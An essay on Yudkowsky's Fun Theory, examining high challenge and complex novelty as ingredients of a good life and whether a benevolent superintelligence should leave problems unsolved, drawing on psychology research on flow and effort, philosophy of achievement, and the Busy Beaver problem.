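# Fun Theory's Ingredients of a Good Life and Whether They Require a Superintelligence to Hold Back

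## What fun theory is and what it might ask of a superintelligence

Fun theory is an inquiry into what would make life worth living in a future without scarcity or drudgery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it, mostly in blog essays from December 2008 and January 2009. He started from the old complaint that hardly anyone would want to live in a utopia.

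The usual example is the Christian heaven, with its golden streets and its promise that nobody will ever have to work again. That would appeal to a tired and penniless peasant, but in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine the same peasant two months later, when heaven might be less fun. Fully automated societies have the same problem. Someone coming off a night shift would be glad to hear that machines will do all the work, but this describes only what she can stop doing.

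In "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" (17 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that people who try to imagine utopia picture the moment when they hear the good news, when they ought to picture an ordinary moment of daily life ten years later, according to the summary in the essay's rerun on LessWrong, the community website that now hosts his essays. He also argued that people believe they should enjoy activities that they don't. He suggested that endless hymn-singing survives in pictures of heaven because believers think they ought to like praying and so can't point out that it sounds dull.

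Yudkowsky was criticizing the popular idea of heaven, as an example of what people come up with when they try to imagine a perfect life. Under *31 Laws of Fun*, a commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the Bible's only substantial description of heaven takes up the last two chapters of Revelation, that nearly all theologians read its jasper and gold as symbols, and that the hymns come from an earlier chapter, set during the apocalypse. This correction does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. George Orwell had made the same criticism decades earlier. In a passage quoted on LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, he calls it a commonplace that heaven as usually portrayed would attract nobody.

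### From a 2002 essay to 31 laws

Yudkowsky's first attempt at the subject was *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. He opened with worries people raise about very long lives and very powerful minds. Would eternal life be boring? Does fun need artificial danger? Would a person have to rewire herself to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs?

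He thought one inexhaustible and unobjectionable kind of fun would be enough to answer the charge, so he didn't try to describe the best possible future. His candidate was solving complex, novel problems that break down into subproblems, which break down again, with the solver's emotions engaged at every level and not only at the end. He admitted that he had no full mathematical treatment, and that the whole discussion assumed people would keep some part of the human mind indefinitely.

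Yudkowsky found love more difficult. In a safe enough world, nobody will ever save a spouse's life, because no spouse will ever be in danger. You can only help someone you love if they badly want something they can't get alone. He saw two ways to keep such help possible. One was to leave people with a few unfulfilled desires, which he called managed unhappiness. The other was to adjust human emotions so that giving someone a benefit feels as good as averting a disaster. He was fairly comfortable with adjusting emotions. For instance, he thought it acceptable to disable whatever part of the mind makes people insist that unhappiness is only real if it is unavoidable.

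By 2009 he was warier of altering minds. The 31 laws include a warning that tampering with minds is far more fraught than tampering with bodies and environments, and advice to look for a change in the environment first. This shift affects what anyone should ask of a powerful AI. If engineers could alter people so that they no longer minded being unnecessary, an AI could solve every problem and nobody would feel the loss. But if people stay roughly as they are, the world has to suit them, which may mean that the AI leaves some things undone.

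The 2002 page now carries a notice that the later essays have made it obsolete. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 of them. *31 Laws of Fun*, which followed on 26 January 2009, is a summary without the background theory, addressed to "the would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world where people might actually want to live. (In 2002 Yudkowsky had told authors that they still couldn't write a story set after the singularity.)

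Yudkowsky was not writing only for novelists. In his guide to the essays, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, he complained that conservatives routinely cite endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lifespans, against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and occasionally against the Enlightenment ideal of a better future. He added that if no one can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work for one.

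Yudkowsky also used fun theory to argue against theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. One standard explanation is that hardship gives people freedom, responsibility and the chance to become self-reliant. He agrees that these are good things, but argues that a benevolent designer who wanted to supply them would have built a quite different world. The last purpose listed in LessWrong's rerun of *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* is to help people see how much work it takes to design an AI that can play a good role in a life worth living, by showing how many things go into such a life.

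Some readers of the essays took the question further. Ziesche and Yampolskiy treated it academically in *Artificial Fun* (2016), asking which non-boring activities different kinds of minds could perform. Richard Ngo's *Implementations of immortality* (2018) opens with a note that an essay by Yudkowsky was still the best Ngo had read on designing utopias.

### Four ingredients out of a longer list

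Fun theory tries to describe eudaimonia. Aristotle used this ancient Greek word for the highest human good, and translators usually render it as "happiness", which is a little misleading. Here it means a life that goes well as a whole, rather than one that merely feels pleasant. Someone who spent eternity with an electrode in the pleasure centre of her brain would feel wonderful, but few parents would pick that life for their children.

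Yudkowsky thinks many separate features contribute to eudaimonia, and that a future that maximised one of them and dropped the rest would probably be a bad place to live. His test for including a feature is whether people would, on reflection, want it for themselves and others. Even boredom passes, and *In Praise of Boredom* treats it as a human value. He thinks people should get bored of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers over and over, but not of breathing. Switching boredom off would make any heaven bearable, but he thinks people have good reason to keep it.

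Four of these ingredients bear closely on how much an AI should do for people. Yudkowsky published his essays on them daily from 19 to 22 December 2008. High challenge means replacing drudgery with demanding work worth doing, rather than simply making life easier. Complex novelty means that people keep encountering new things, preferably ones that teach them something. Living by one's own strength means that people do things for themselves, using their own minds and bodies or tools they understand, and become more capable over time. Sensory richness, which Yudkowsky called sensual experience, means that daily life fully engages the senses and the body as well as the brain, as it would on a savanna but not in a windowless office.

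The full list is much longer. Each person's life should get better over time, and the specific improvements should come as pleasant surprises. Nobody should have to compete with six billion others on a single playing field. Yudkowsky would resist offering people artificially perfect romantic partners, because other human minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and a life that involves them less is simpler. He concedes that the list is incomplete and mentions that he never got round to humour.

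Some of the laws conflict. People should make their own destinies, for example, yet extra options can leave them worse off, and a dangerous option may need a lock that is hard to open. Yudkowsky jokingly leaves meeting all the requirements at once "as an exercise to the reader", at least for now. He offers no general rule for which law should take priority when two conflict, so anyone who argues from the list to a conclusion about AI has to supply one.

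### What a well-meaning superintelligence should do

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Fun theory assumes one that shares human values, which Yudkowsky thinks would be hard to build. In his view, an AI with randomly chosen goals would very probably leave the galaxy worthless. He argues that an AI's goals must be chosen with precision because so few would lead to a good future. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he specifies that he means a positive, successful future, and says the failures are probably just blank. Fun theory therefore leaves aside how to control a hostile machine and concerns what a superintelligence with human values should do when it can do almost anything.

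People want their problems solved, and many also want to solve them themselves. A superintelligence that shared human values would share both wishes. To decide whether to hold back, it would have to judge which wish people would put first if they knew more and thought faster.

Restraint here means that a superintelligence chooses not to do something helpful that it could do. Someone might draw either of two conclusions about restraint from the four ingredients. The strong claim is that a superintelligence must leave some problems unsolved, even though it could solve them and doing so would otherwise be good. The modest claim is that everyone must still have something worthwhile to do, whatever the superintelligence has solved.

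The words "would otherwise be good" exclude some easy cases. A machine that declines to design a new nerve poison isn't showing the relevant kind of restraint, since nobody should want the design. The word "some" lets a person hold the strong claim and still want machines to solve many problems, including curing every cancer. Yudkowsky expects that a true eutopia (literally, a good place) will have few victims who need rescuing, and he doesn't propose keeping people in danger so that others can rescue them.

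Under the strong claim, a superintelligence that could help and means well holds back for people's own good, which makes it very nearly the God of theodicy. Yudkowsky rejects that defence of the world as it stands. Anyone who draws the strong claim from his essays therefore needs the unsolved problems to be well chosen, rather than leftover misery that happens to build character.

Suppose someone loves proving theorems but lives in a world where a machine can prove them all. This is no longer very hypothetical. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who responded that he didn't expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Pagel's *What does it mean anymore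 to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that two months later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

Under the strong claim, a superintelligence should leave some theorems unproved, even though the proofs would be worth having and it could produce them quickly. Under the modest claim, it may prove and publish everything, provided the theorem-lover still has something worthwhile to do. She could still do mathematics, either by looking for her own proof without reading the machine's or by studying the machine's until she understands it. She could also do something unrelated, such as beekeeping.

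Neither claim implies the other. A world with a contented beekeeper satisfies the modest claim even if the machine has left no problem unsolved, which would violate the strong one. A world where the machine has set aside ten open problems satisfies the strong claim, but it may leave the beekeeper with nothing if all ten are far beyond her.

Working mathematicians have reacted in ways that fit both. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Kevin Buzzard describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma, a small intermediate result, until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt and left the student wondering what the point was. He also reports that an advisory group of senior mathematicians has asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their proprietary models. That comes close to a request for restraint, but the group was responding to news that OpenAI held many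 unpublished results, and it also asked for their responsible release and for money to help people understand them.

Understanding is also the theme of *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. They hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual insight. If they are right, the theorem-lover can still have much of what she valued after the machine has finished, because she still has to understand the proof herself. But the medallists fear that answers produced in bulk could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

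Yudkowsky doesn't explicitly choose between the two claims in his laws. He says that human minds shouldn't have to share a playing field with vastly superior ones, and that real AIs can probably be "neither sentient nor meddlesome". A machine that met that standard would leave the theorem-lover alone, but it could still have every proof on file. He also warns that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never uses it, and a file of finished proofs provides a way around. If the file spoils the work for her, and would spoil anything else she turned to, then meeting the modest claim requires meeting the strong one too.

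## High challenge: effort that can fail

A machine's file of finished proofs would help the theorem-lover if she only wanted the theorem proved, but it could spoil her work if she wanted more from it than that. Yudkowsky's essay "High Challenge" is about why people so often want more than the result.

Yudkowsky's "High Challenge" begins with a familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work, including intellectual work such as engineering, while people sit back and own the capital. In this future, people won't be bored because they'll have wonderful computer games, and programs to help when they get stuck on the tasks that take effort. Yudkowsky points out that it is wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder while another makes it easier. If people play to collect gold and experience points, it would be simpler to make the game easy from the start, so that they collect more per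 hour. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leaves people looking at a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever, or perhaps a robot looking at it for them.

Each step is reasonable if people play for the gold, a premise Yudkowsky wants the reader to give up. The middle step was already happening when he wrote. One commenter pointed out that players of the popular online game World of Warcraft had add-ons that looked up items and helped them trade. Another had written scripts so that bots could do the dull parts of a similar game, which stopped being fun after about a year.

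If people freed from work would spend their time on games, which Yudkowsky calls synthetic work, they would be swapping one kind of effort for another. He therefore proposes that futurists talk about removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work, rather than about getting rid of work. He doesn't define quality, though he mentions that games are less stressful and more engaging than most jobs, and also more artificial and more isolating. A commenter offered the rough test that work is whatever you would rather have someone else do, such as cleaning the toilet. Machines can take over such chores and hardly anyone will miss them. The test is less helpful for the doctoral student whose lemma ChatGPT proved, because the student presumably wanted both to have the lemma proved and to be the one who proved it.

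### Valuing the route as well as the result

Yudkowsky thinks many goals can't serve as the long-term meaning of a life because they end once people achieve them. He wants goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. In his terms, people should value "4D states, rather than 3D states", meaning stretches of history rather than snapshots.

Let s_t be the complete state of the world at time t, and let T be the end of the period in question. Someone who cares only about results has a value function V(s_T), which gives the same score to any two histories that end in the same state. Someone who cares about the route has a function V(s_0, s_1, ..., s_T), which can score those two histories differently. The first function is a special case of the second, so writing value in the second form doesn't commit anyone to the disputed claim that the earlier states matter.

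The earlier states also have to matter in the right way. The sum of the pleasure in each moment, u(s_0) + u(s_1) + ... + u(s_T), covers the whole history, but it could be enormous for a person in front of the "YOU WIN" screen if engineers made the screen pleasant enough. Yudkowsky needs a function that depends on how the states are connected, for example on whether a runner's effort brought about her win. Trajectory value, in this sense, depends on how a situation came about and not only on the final situation.

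Yudkowsky would prefer the valuable process to consist of doing things rather than passively enjoying them, as in some pictures of Nirvana. He declines to argue that activity is good because it's human nature, since people may wish their nature were different. But he doesn't wish to become "a happy blob", and he thinks that counts as a reason. It's a reason for anyone who shares the wish, but the essay contains little that would persuade someone who would be glad to be the blob.

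### A race and a cure for cancer

Sometimes only the outcome matters. In Yudkowsky's example, you have spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends and allies along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers you a cure for thirty dollars. He says that "you shut up and take it," because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might have had solving the problem.

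He describes this as a snapshot goal: you want "no cancer" to go from false to true. That isn't quite right, because a function that depended only on the final state would assign the same value to a cure today and a cure in twenty years, provided both arrived before T. The suffering of patients in the meantime matters, and it is spread along the trajectory too. The researcher's satisfaction is therefore one value among several, and here a very small one.

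The result matters much less in a footrace, because nobody needs a particular person to be at the far end of a track. Yudkowsky says it matters that the other racers are real, that you have a real chance of winning or losing, and that you run with your own skill and willpower rather than just press a button marked "Win". Somebody also has to experience the race, because a mindless program that simulated its bare outline trillions of times a second would be worth nothing. He sums up these conditions as true effort, true victory and true experience.

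One commenter, who liked baking fruitcakes, wondered why people needed the victory. The commenter suggested that if a goal were important, an AI could achieve it while people did the enjoyable part. Yudkowsky holds roughly this view about curing cancer, but it doesn't work for a race, because racing requires people to care at least a little about who finishes first.

Under Yudkowsky's proviso, a runner loses her "real chance" only if some outside process explicitly chose her to win. She still has a fair race even if the laws of physics determined the winner long before it began. An AI that slowed her rivals by half a second out of kindness would break the proviso, even if no one ever found out.

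### Memories of a race that never happened

A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the distinction between 3D and 4D makes no difference. Brains store memories physically, so a snapshot of the world at time T already includes the runner's memory of her race. The reader asked why we shouldn't just value the snapshot.

Suppose Ana ran a hard marathon last year, while Beth slept through that day and a technician gave her the same memories. Both women now remember wanting to stop at mile twenty, and both are equally proud that they didn't. If only memories matter, Beth has everything Ana got from the marathon. Most people would probably deny this, and Beth might well be upset to learn that her memories were implanted.

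The reader can reasonably reply that V(s_T) can tell the two women apart after all, because a snapshot of the whole world includes the race's timing records and Ana's worn cartilage as well as the two brains. The technician could try to forge this evidence too. But if physical laws determine the past as uniquely as the future, as they do in classical mechanics, two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present. A complete snapshot then contains enough information to reconstruct the entire history, and a suitable V(s_T) could reproduce any trajectory function.

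This preserves the notation, but the objection still fails, because a function that depends on whether Ana really ran, as shown by cartilage and timing records, places value on the run. Memories are only evidence of the run, and someone can fake them. That would matter a good deal with a powerful AI. If it were told to fill the world with people who remember great victories, it could create the memories without the victories, which would be like showing those people the "YOU WIN" screen.

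Yudkowsky had already argued that a person may reasonably care whether the one they love is human or a very convincing chatbot, even if they could never tell the difference. His view of Ana and Beth follows from that argument. Someone who thinks only experience counts will reject both judgments and say that Beth has lost nothing and has avoided the strain on her knees.

### Difficulty, flow and achievement

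Challenge in Yudkowsky's sense is easy to confuse with related concepts, and an AI that pursued the wrong one could make serious mistakes.

Difficulty is a property of a task. In their review of the psychology of effort, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, separate it from effort, which is how intensely someone works. Remembering seven items is harder than remembering three, whoever is doing it. People usually try harder when a task is harder, but they stop doing so when the reward is too small or the demand too great. So an AI can't make lives more challenging simply by making tasks harder. It might just get people to give up. A challenge has to be worth the trouble, and within reach of the person who takes it on, and it has to be possible to fail. (One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further and said that a game is no fun until he has actually failed at it,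 repeatedly.)

Flow is a state of mind. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word for complete absorption in an activity, and he thought it most likely when the difficulty of the task matches the person's skill. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose a different cause. They think flow depends on how much a person learns about the end, E, by seeing how the means, M, turned out. The measure is mutual information:

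I(M;E) = H(M) − H(M|E)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty about the means beforehand, and H(M|E) is the uncertainty about the means that remains once you know the end. The formula gives the same answer with M and E swapped, so it also measures how much knowing the means reduces uncertainty about the end. If a dart player hits the target half the time and wins a prize exactly when she hits, each throw carries one bit of information about the prize, the maximum for two outcomes. If a hit wins only nine times in ten and a miss wins one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53 bits, and if the prize has nothing to do with the throw, it drops to zero.

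Melnikoff and colleagues tested this with a game in which players had to press the spacebar before a tile vanished. Unknown to the players, some tiles vanished after 250 milliseconds, too fast for nearly everyone, and the rest stayed for 750 milliseconds, long enough for anyone. Players felt they were slightly too slow on some tries and just in time on others. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, reported flow rose with the mutual information, I(M;E). Across the combinations of game settings, the flow predicted by their statistical model correlated with mutual information at 0.88. Because this correlation is between averages, it supports the overall pattern the theory predicts but is little help in predicting how absorbed any one player will be.

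The participants were absorbed in a game whose hits and misses the experimenters had decided in advance. Melnikoff and colleagues also cite slot machines, which take no skill, as a strong source of flow. If flow were all that people wanted from a challenge, a superintelligence could supply it indefinitely with rigged tile games while solving every real problem itself.

Achievement is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines it as a difficult process that competently causes its product. The product may be worthless. Climbing Everest is an achievement, even though standing on top has little or no value and going there by helicopter would not count. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Luck can play a part, as it did in the discovery of penicillin, provided the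 person was competent enough to deserve the credit.

Bradford also offers an explanation of why difficulty is good, which "High Challenge" does not. She thinks people live well partly by exercising characteristic human capacities, including the will and reason. Difficult activities exercise the will heavily, and acting competently exercises reason.

Still, achievement and challenge don't always occur together. Someone who works on a cancer cure for twenty years and fails has had a challenge but has not achieved the cure. Bradford also accepts that washing all your clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, though there is little chance of failing and Yudkowsky would surely call it low-quality work. She explains that you shouldn't bother because you have more valuable achievements to pursue, but points out that people do bother with comparable things, like brewing their own beer when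 better beer is easy to buy.

Her account would have an alarming consequence if an AI acted on it. She compares two novelists who write equally good novels, one of whom loses his wife, his house and his dog along the way. She judges his the greater achievement because it was harder. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) replies with a case adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England, but William gets schooling and the London theatre, while Judith gets housework and an unwanted marriage, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If difficulty is what makes achievement valuable, Judith's troubles add to the essential value of her work, and a benevolent superintelligence would have some reason, however weak, not to relieve her of them.

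Bradford can reply that William's poems are better for the world while Judith's effort is worth more as an achievement, and that readers confuse the two. But Hirji then supposes that both poets face equal difficulty, and Bradford's verdict on the case still looks wrong. William struggles with the poem itself, while Judith struggles to get to write at all, and her circumstances deny her the chance to find out how good she could be.

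This adds some of the detail missing from Yudkowsky's talk of low-quality and high-quality work. Difficulty is often worth keeping when it is part of the activity itself, but not when it only has to be overcome before the activity can begin. For example, a machine that did Judith's housework would save her a great deal of effort and leave her with more challenge.

Hirji also doubts that achievement needs effort at all, since part of what people admire in a master is that the work has become easy. A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point with the example of a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without much practice. If the value comes from actually exercising the will, it doesn't help Bradford to reply that the poems would be hard for almost anyone else. These examples suggest that challenge is one good thing in a life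 and that effortless excellence may be another, which fits Yudkowsky's long list better than it fits a theory built around difficulty.

### How much people enjoy effort

None of this would matter much if people disliked challenges. The evidence that they enjoy well-matched ones is weaker than the popularity of the concept of flow suggests.

Fong, Zaleski and Leach combined 28 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. They found a moderate correlation between flow and the balance of challenge and skill, and a smaller one (z = 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variation between people) between that balance and intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. The correlations were weaker in work and education than in leisure and sport. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, had run three studies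 that measured flow separately from challenge and skill. Balance only partly predicted flow, and the link varied with how important people thought the activity was.

Another problem is that all 28 studies relied on people's own ratings of difficulty and skill, according to Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*. Some measured balance with part of the same questionnaire that measured flow, which almost guarantees a correlation, since people are unlikely to describe a task as both "too hard" and just right.

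Cutting and colleagues therefore controlled the difficulty themselves. They built a short tactical board game with an AI opponent that aimed for a chosen final margin, whatever the human did. They assigned 311 people to one of three versions, in which the AI was set to lose by 15 points, draw, or win by 15. Everyone won in the easy version, and 94 per cent lost in the hard one. Yet average enjoyment scores were 39.3, 38.2 and 37.5, a difference well within chance, and the version people played explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. When the researchers said the paid part was over, 20 per cent of the easy group chose to play again, compared with 29 per cent of the draw group and 30 per cent of the hard group, which wasn't a significant difference either.

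This is one pre-registered experiment, and each player had only two full games, so the game may have been new enough to be fun at any difficulty. Because the AI adapted to each player, nobody's margin improved much from one game to the next, so the study can't rule out that people enjoy getting better rather than difficulty itself. Earlier experiments with objective measures had conflicting results. In a large online maths game, people played longer the easier it was, but a follow-up found that a middling difficulty did best when players had deliberately chosen their own level.

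The experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's proviso. Although an outside process chose the result of every game, the players reported a high sense of control over what happened, with no significant difference between the three versions. Cutting and colleagues had no comparison group with an honest opponent, so they can't say whether the steering had any drawbacks. But the players evidently didn't need a real chance of winning to enjoy themselves. If the proviso is correct, it is for the same reason that Beth is missing something, which a survey of enjoyment won't detect.

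Research on effort is more encouraging, though the findings are mixed. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola start from the law of least work, which holds that animals and people learn to choose the option that takes less effort when the rewards are equal. People will even accept a smaller reward to avoid thinking hard. But they also pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made, and they donate more to a charity when raising the money involves a five-mile run rather than a picnic.

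The review is narrative and reports no pooled effect size, but it includes a simple model. The expected value of an effort is the sum of each possible outcome's value, weighted by its probability, plus the value of the effort itself. Effort can magnify the outcome, so that winning feels better and losing feels worse the harder you tried. It can also be rewarding while it lasts, whatever happens. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for the first effect. They admit that the familiar claim that mountaineers value climbing because it is arduous rests on anecdote.

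Some of the supporting findings don't help Yudkowsky much. Rats, starlings and locusts also prefer food that they got through effort or hardship, and one explanation is that anything seems better when you're tired and hungry. This is a fact about how animals learn what to like, and it hardly shows that a superintelligence should keep them tired. *Effort paradox redux*, a later chapter by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, describes effort as something that people both avoid and pursue.

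People who would happily join a gruelling charity run become less likely to do so when there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause. This is the most relevant finding for a world with a superintelligence, which would offer an easy alternative to almost every hard task. Neuroscience News reports on another review, which suggests that people are averse to wasted effort rather than to effort itself. In the studies it covered, people preferred the easier path when the rewards were strictly equal, but not when the harder path brought enough extra benefit.

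### What high challenge asks of an AI

Taken alone, high challenge requires very little restraint from an AI. It gives no reason to withhold a cancer cure, and it supports handing housework to machines. It does require an AI not to choose the winner of a contest that people want to win for themselves, even if the loser would be delighted by discreet help and would never find out about it. This restraint doesn't leave a problem unsolved, because someone has to lose whether or not the AI helps.

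High challenge also doesn't require that the outcomes that depend on human effort be important. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and people still train for marathons. Even if a superintelligence solved every important problem, people could still have true effort, true victory and true experience in a race. So far, this supports the modest claim but not the strong one.

The charity run is a harder case because its runners also wanted to raise money, so an easier source of money removed part of the reason to run. People also want the results of much of their hardest work, including medicine and most of mathematics. An AI could try to protect such work without giving up the results by solving the problem and hiding the answer until somebody asked for it. The fundraising studies offer some support for this idea, because the easy option did its damage there when it was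 obvious. But someone who knows what the AI can do will usually guess that the answer exists, so hiding it may not remove the shortcut Yudkowsky warned about.

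## Complex novelty: whether worthwhile problems run out

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer is a software copy of a human mind who can edit what he enjoys. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory, a branch of mathematics. A program that supervises his mind gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one engrosses him while it lasts.

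Yudkowsky opens *Complex Novelty* (2008) with this passage and calls it "utterly horrifying", even though carving table legs takes skill and Peer can presumably spoil one, so the work might pass for a challenge. Yudkowsky might carve one leg himself if he could learn something non-obvious from it. But Peer learned nothing from his latest leg that he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328, and he enjoys carving only because he altered himself to. Yudkowsky thinks Peer might as well have altered himself to love noughts and crosses.

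Some readers defended Peer. One asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table, and wanted more respect for the plain pleasure of making things. Another pointed out that Peer hadn't run out of harder pursuits, since his supervising program picked the woodwork at random. On that reading, Egan was describing a mind that no longer needs anything new. Yudkowsky took the passage to mean that after a little group theory and a few operas, only carving table legs would be left, and he set out to show that this was unlikely.

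### How fast Fun Space grows

Yudkowsky uses "Fun Space" to mean the set of problems that are hard enough to occupy a given mind but easy enough for it to make progress on. This set differs between minds and changes as a mind learns.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn several deep ideas by solving it. One is the operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest nearly undisturbed. Another is parity, which explains why twisting can't turn certain arrangements into others. Yudkowsky worked on a Cube on and off for months as a child, then looked up the method in a library book and discovered that somebody had taken his Cube apart and reassembled it in an impossible position.

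Solving a second scrambled Cube may still be fun, but the solver learns much less from it. Yudkowsky doubts that even a four-dimensional version would contain anything as fundamental as parity. Learning is fun, but it leaves less to learn, so a quick learner runs out of fun sooner. If nothing offset this, Peer would do best to make himself so stupid that every table leg he carved was a new challenge.

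Greater ability makes some problems trivial, but it offsets this by bringing others within reach. A chimpanzee can't understand the Cube at all, and inventing group theory is easier if you have solved a Cube first. Yudkowsky judges that humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do, by a wider margin than brain size alone would suggest.

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky guessed that Fun Space grows exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. His 2008 argument relied on a much weaker assumption. A mind of size N can represent about 2^N problems, but nearly all of them are too easy, too hard or too similar to one another. He argued that even if the number of fun problems grew only as N², there would be more than anyone could handle.

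He gives no unit for N, so the claim is hard to check. Suppose someone solves one problem a day. If N is 100, she has 10,000 problems, which last about 27 years. If N is 1,000,000, she has a trillion, which last about 2.7 billion years. Whether growth at this rate is enough depends on N, and nobody knows the value of N for a human mind.

The sum also assumes that cleverer minds don't work faster. The supply lasts F(N)/r(N) days, where F(N) is the number of fun problems and r(N) is how many the mind solves in a day. Suppose a mind with N = 100 solves one a day and speed rises in proportion to N. The larger mind then solves 10,000 a day and has enough problems for about 274,000 years. If speed rises as N², it solves 100 million a day and its supply again lasts only 27 years. So for larger minds to have a longer supply, Fun Space has to grow faster with N than solving speed does. Yudkowsky could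 fairly reply that a problem at the edge of a mind's abilities should take about as long however large the mind is, since otherwise the problem wouldn't be at the edge.

Yudkowsky expects people to move up long before they finish a level, and to feel some regret about it, like a player who wants to kill every monster in the dungeon before going downstairs. Under the N² rule, moving from level N to N + 1 adds 2N + 1 problems. Someone at level 100 would gain 201 problems by moving up one level, so at one problem a day she would never run out if she moved up at least every 201 days. At level 1,000,000, a single step would add more than five thousand years of work.

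This depends on there being higher levels of intelligence to reach. Yudkowsky thinks some insights need a bigger or better-designed brain than any human has, and that there is no maximum. He reads Egan as believing that humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, people can learn more, but becoming smarter would never give them a new class of problems, and there is no Fun Space beyond the human one. The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle this, because it shows only that one past increase in intelligence enlarged Fun Space, not that the next one will.

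### The Busy Beaver

Perhaps only so many insights are as deep as parity, and once people have learned them all they will move on to shallower ones, until the best one left is that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky replies that any list of known insights must be finite, so its finiteness doesn't imply that no others exist. That is true, but it doesn't show that others do exist. He uses a problem in the theory of computation to argue that they do.

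A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. The size of the table depends on how many internal states the machine has. Some machines halt, while others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, you could tell whether any machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. So no finite set of insights, applied mechanically, can determine whether every machine halts, because a program could apply them too. However much people learn, some larger machine will need an idea they don't yet have. Yudkowsky called this suggestive rather than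 conclusive and acknowledged that following the sequence to its end would take infinite time.

When he wrote, mathematicians had proved the first four values, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. In 2024, after two years of work, an online collaboration announced a proof that they were right, in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) describes how the collaboration listed 181,385,789 five-state machines and determined whether each one halts, using software that checks every step of the proof. A standard laptop runs the whole proof in about ten hours, or roughly five thousand machines a second. Very few of those machines can have contained a new lesson, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that many problems contain the same lesson.

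The sixth value is still unknown. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* had 1,303 undecided machines on its main list, or 608 after merging equivalent ones. In 2008 Yudkowsky quoted a lower bound with 2,880 digits. The best bound now comes from a machine that the contributor mxdys found in June 2025, and stating it takes special notation, in which 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. The new bound is about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, a tower whose height is given by a second tower, whose height is given by a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) pointed out that nobody could physically write it out in ordinary notation.

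The search has also produced better support for Yudkowsky than he had at the time. In June 2024 researchers isolated a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, and whether it ever halts depends on a problem like Collatz's. Collatz asked whether you always reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. So predicting whether a machine halts can require solving a hard problem in number theory even when the machine has only six states. The lessons still repeat, though. BusyBeaverWiki lists nine machines with problems of this kind that almost certainly run forever, and they fall into two families.

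### Problems that people care about

An endless supply of problems is of little use to someone who finds them all pointless. Yudkowsky granted that a person might not want to spend eternity studying the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines. A commenter couldn't see how solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making the nth table leg.

Yudkowsky tried to deal with this in 2002 by proposing that "a necessary and sufficient condition" for an inexhaustible and acceptable source of fun is emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of genuinely novel problems. He modeled involvement at every level of a problem on eating, where people enjoy the smell, taste and chewing, not just a reward in proportion to the calories.

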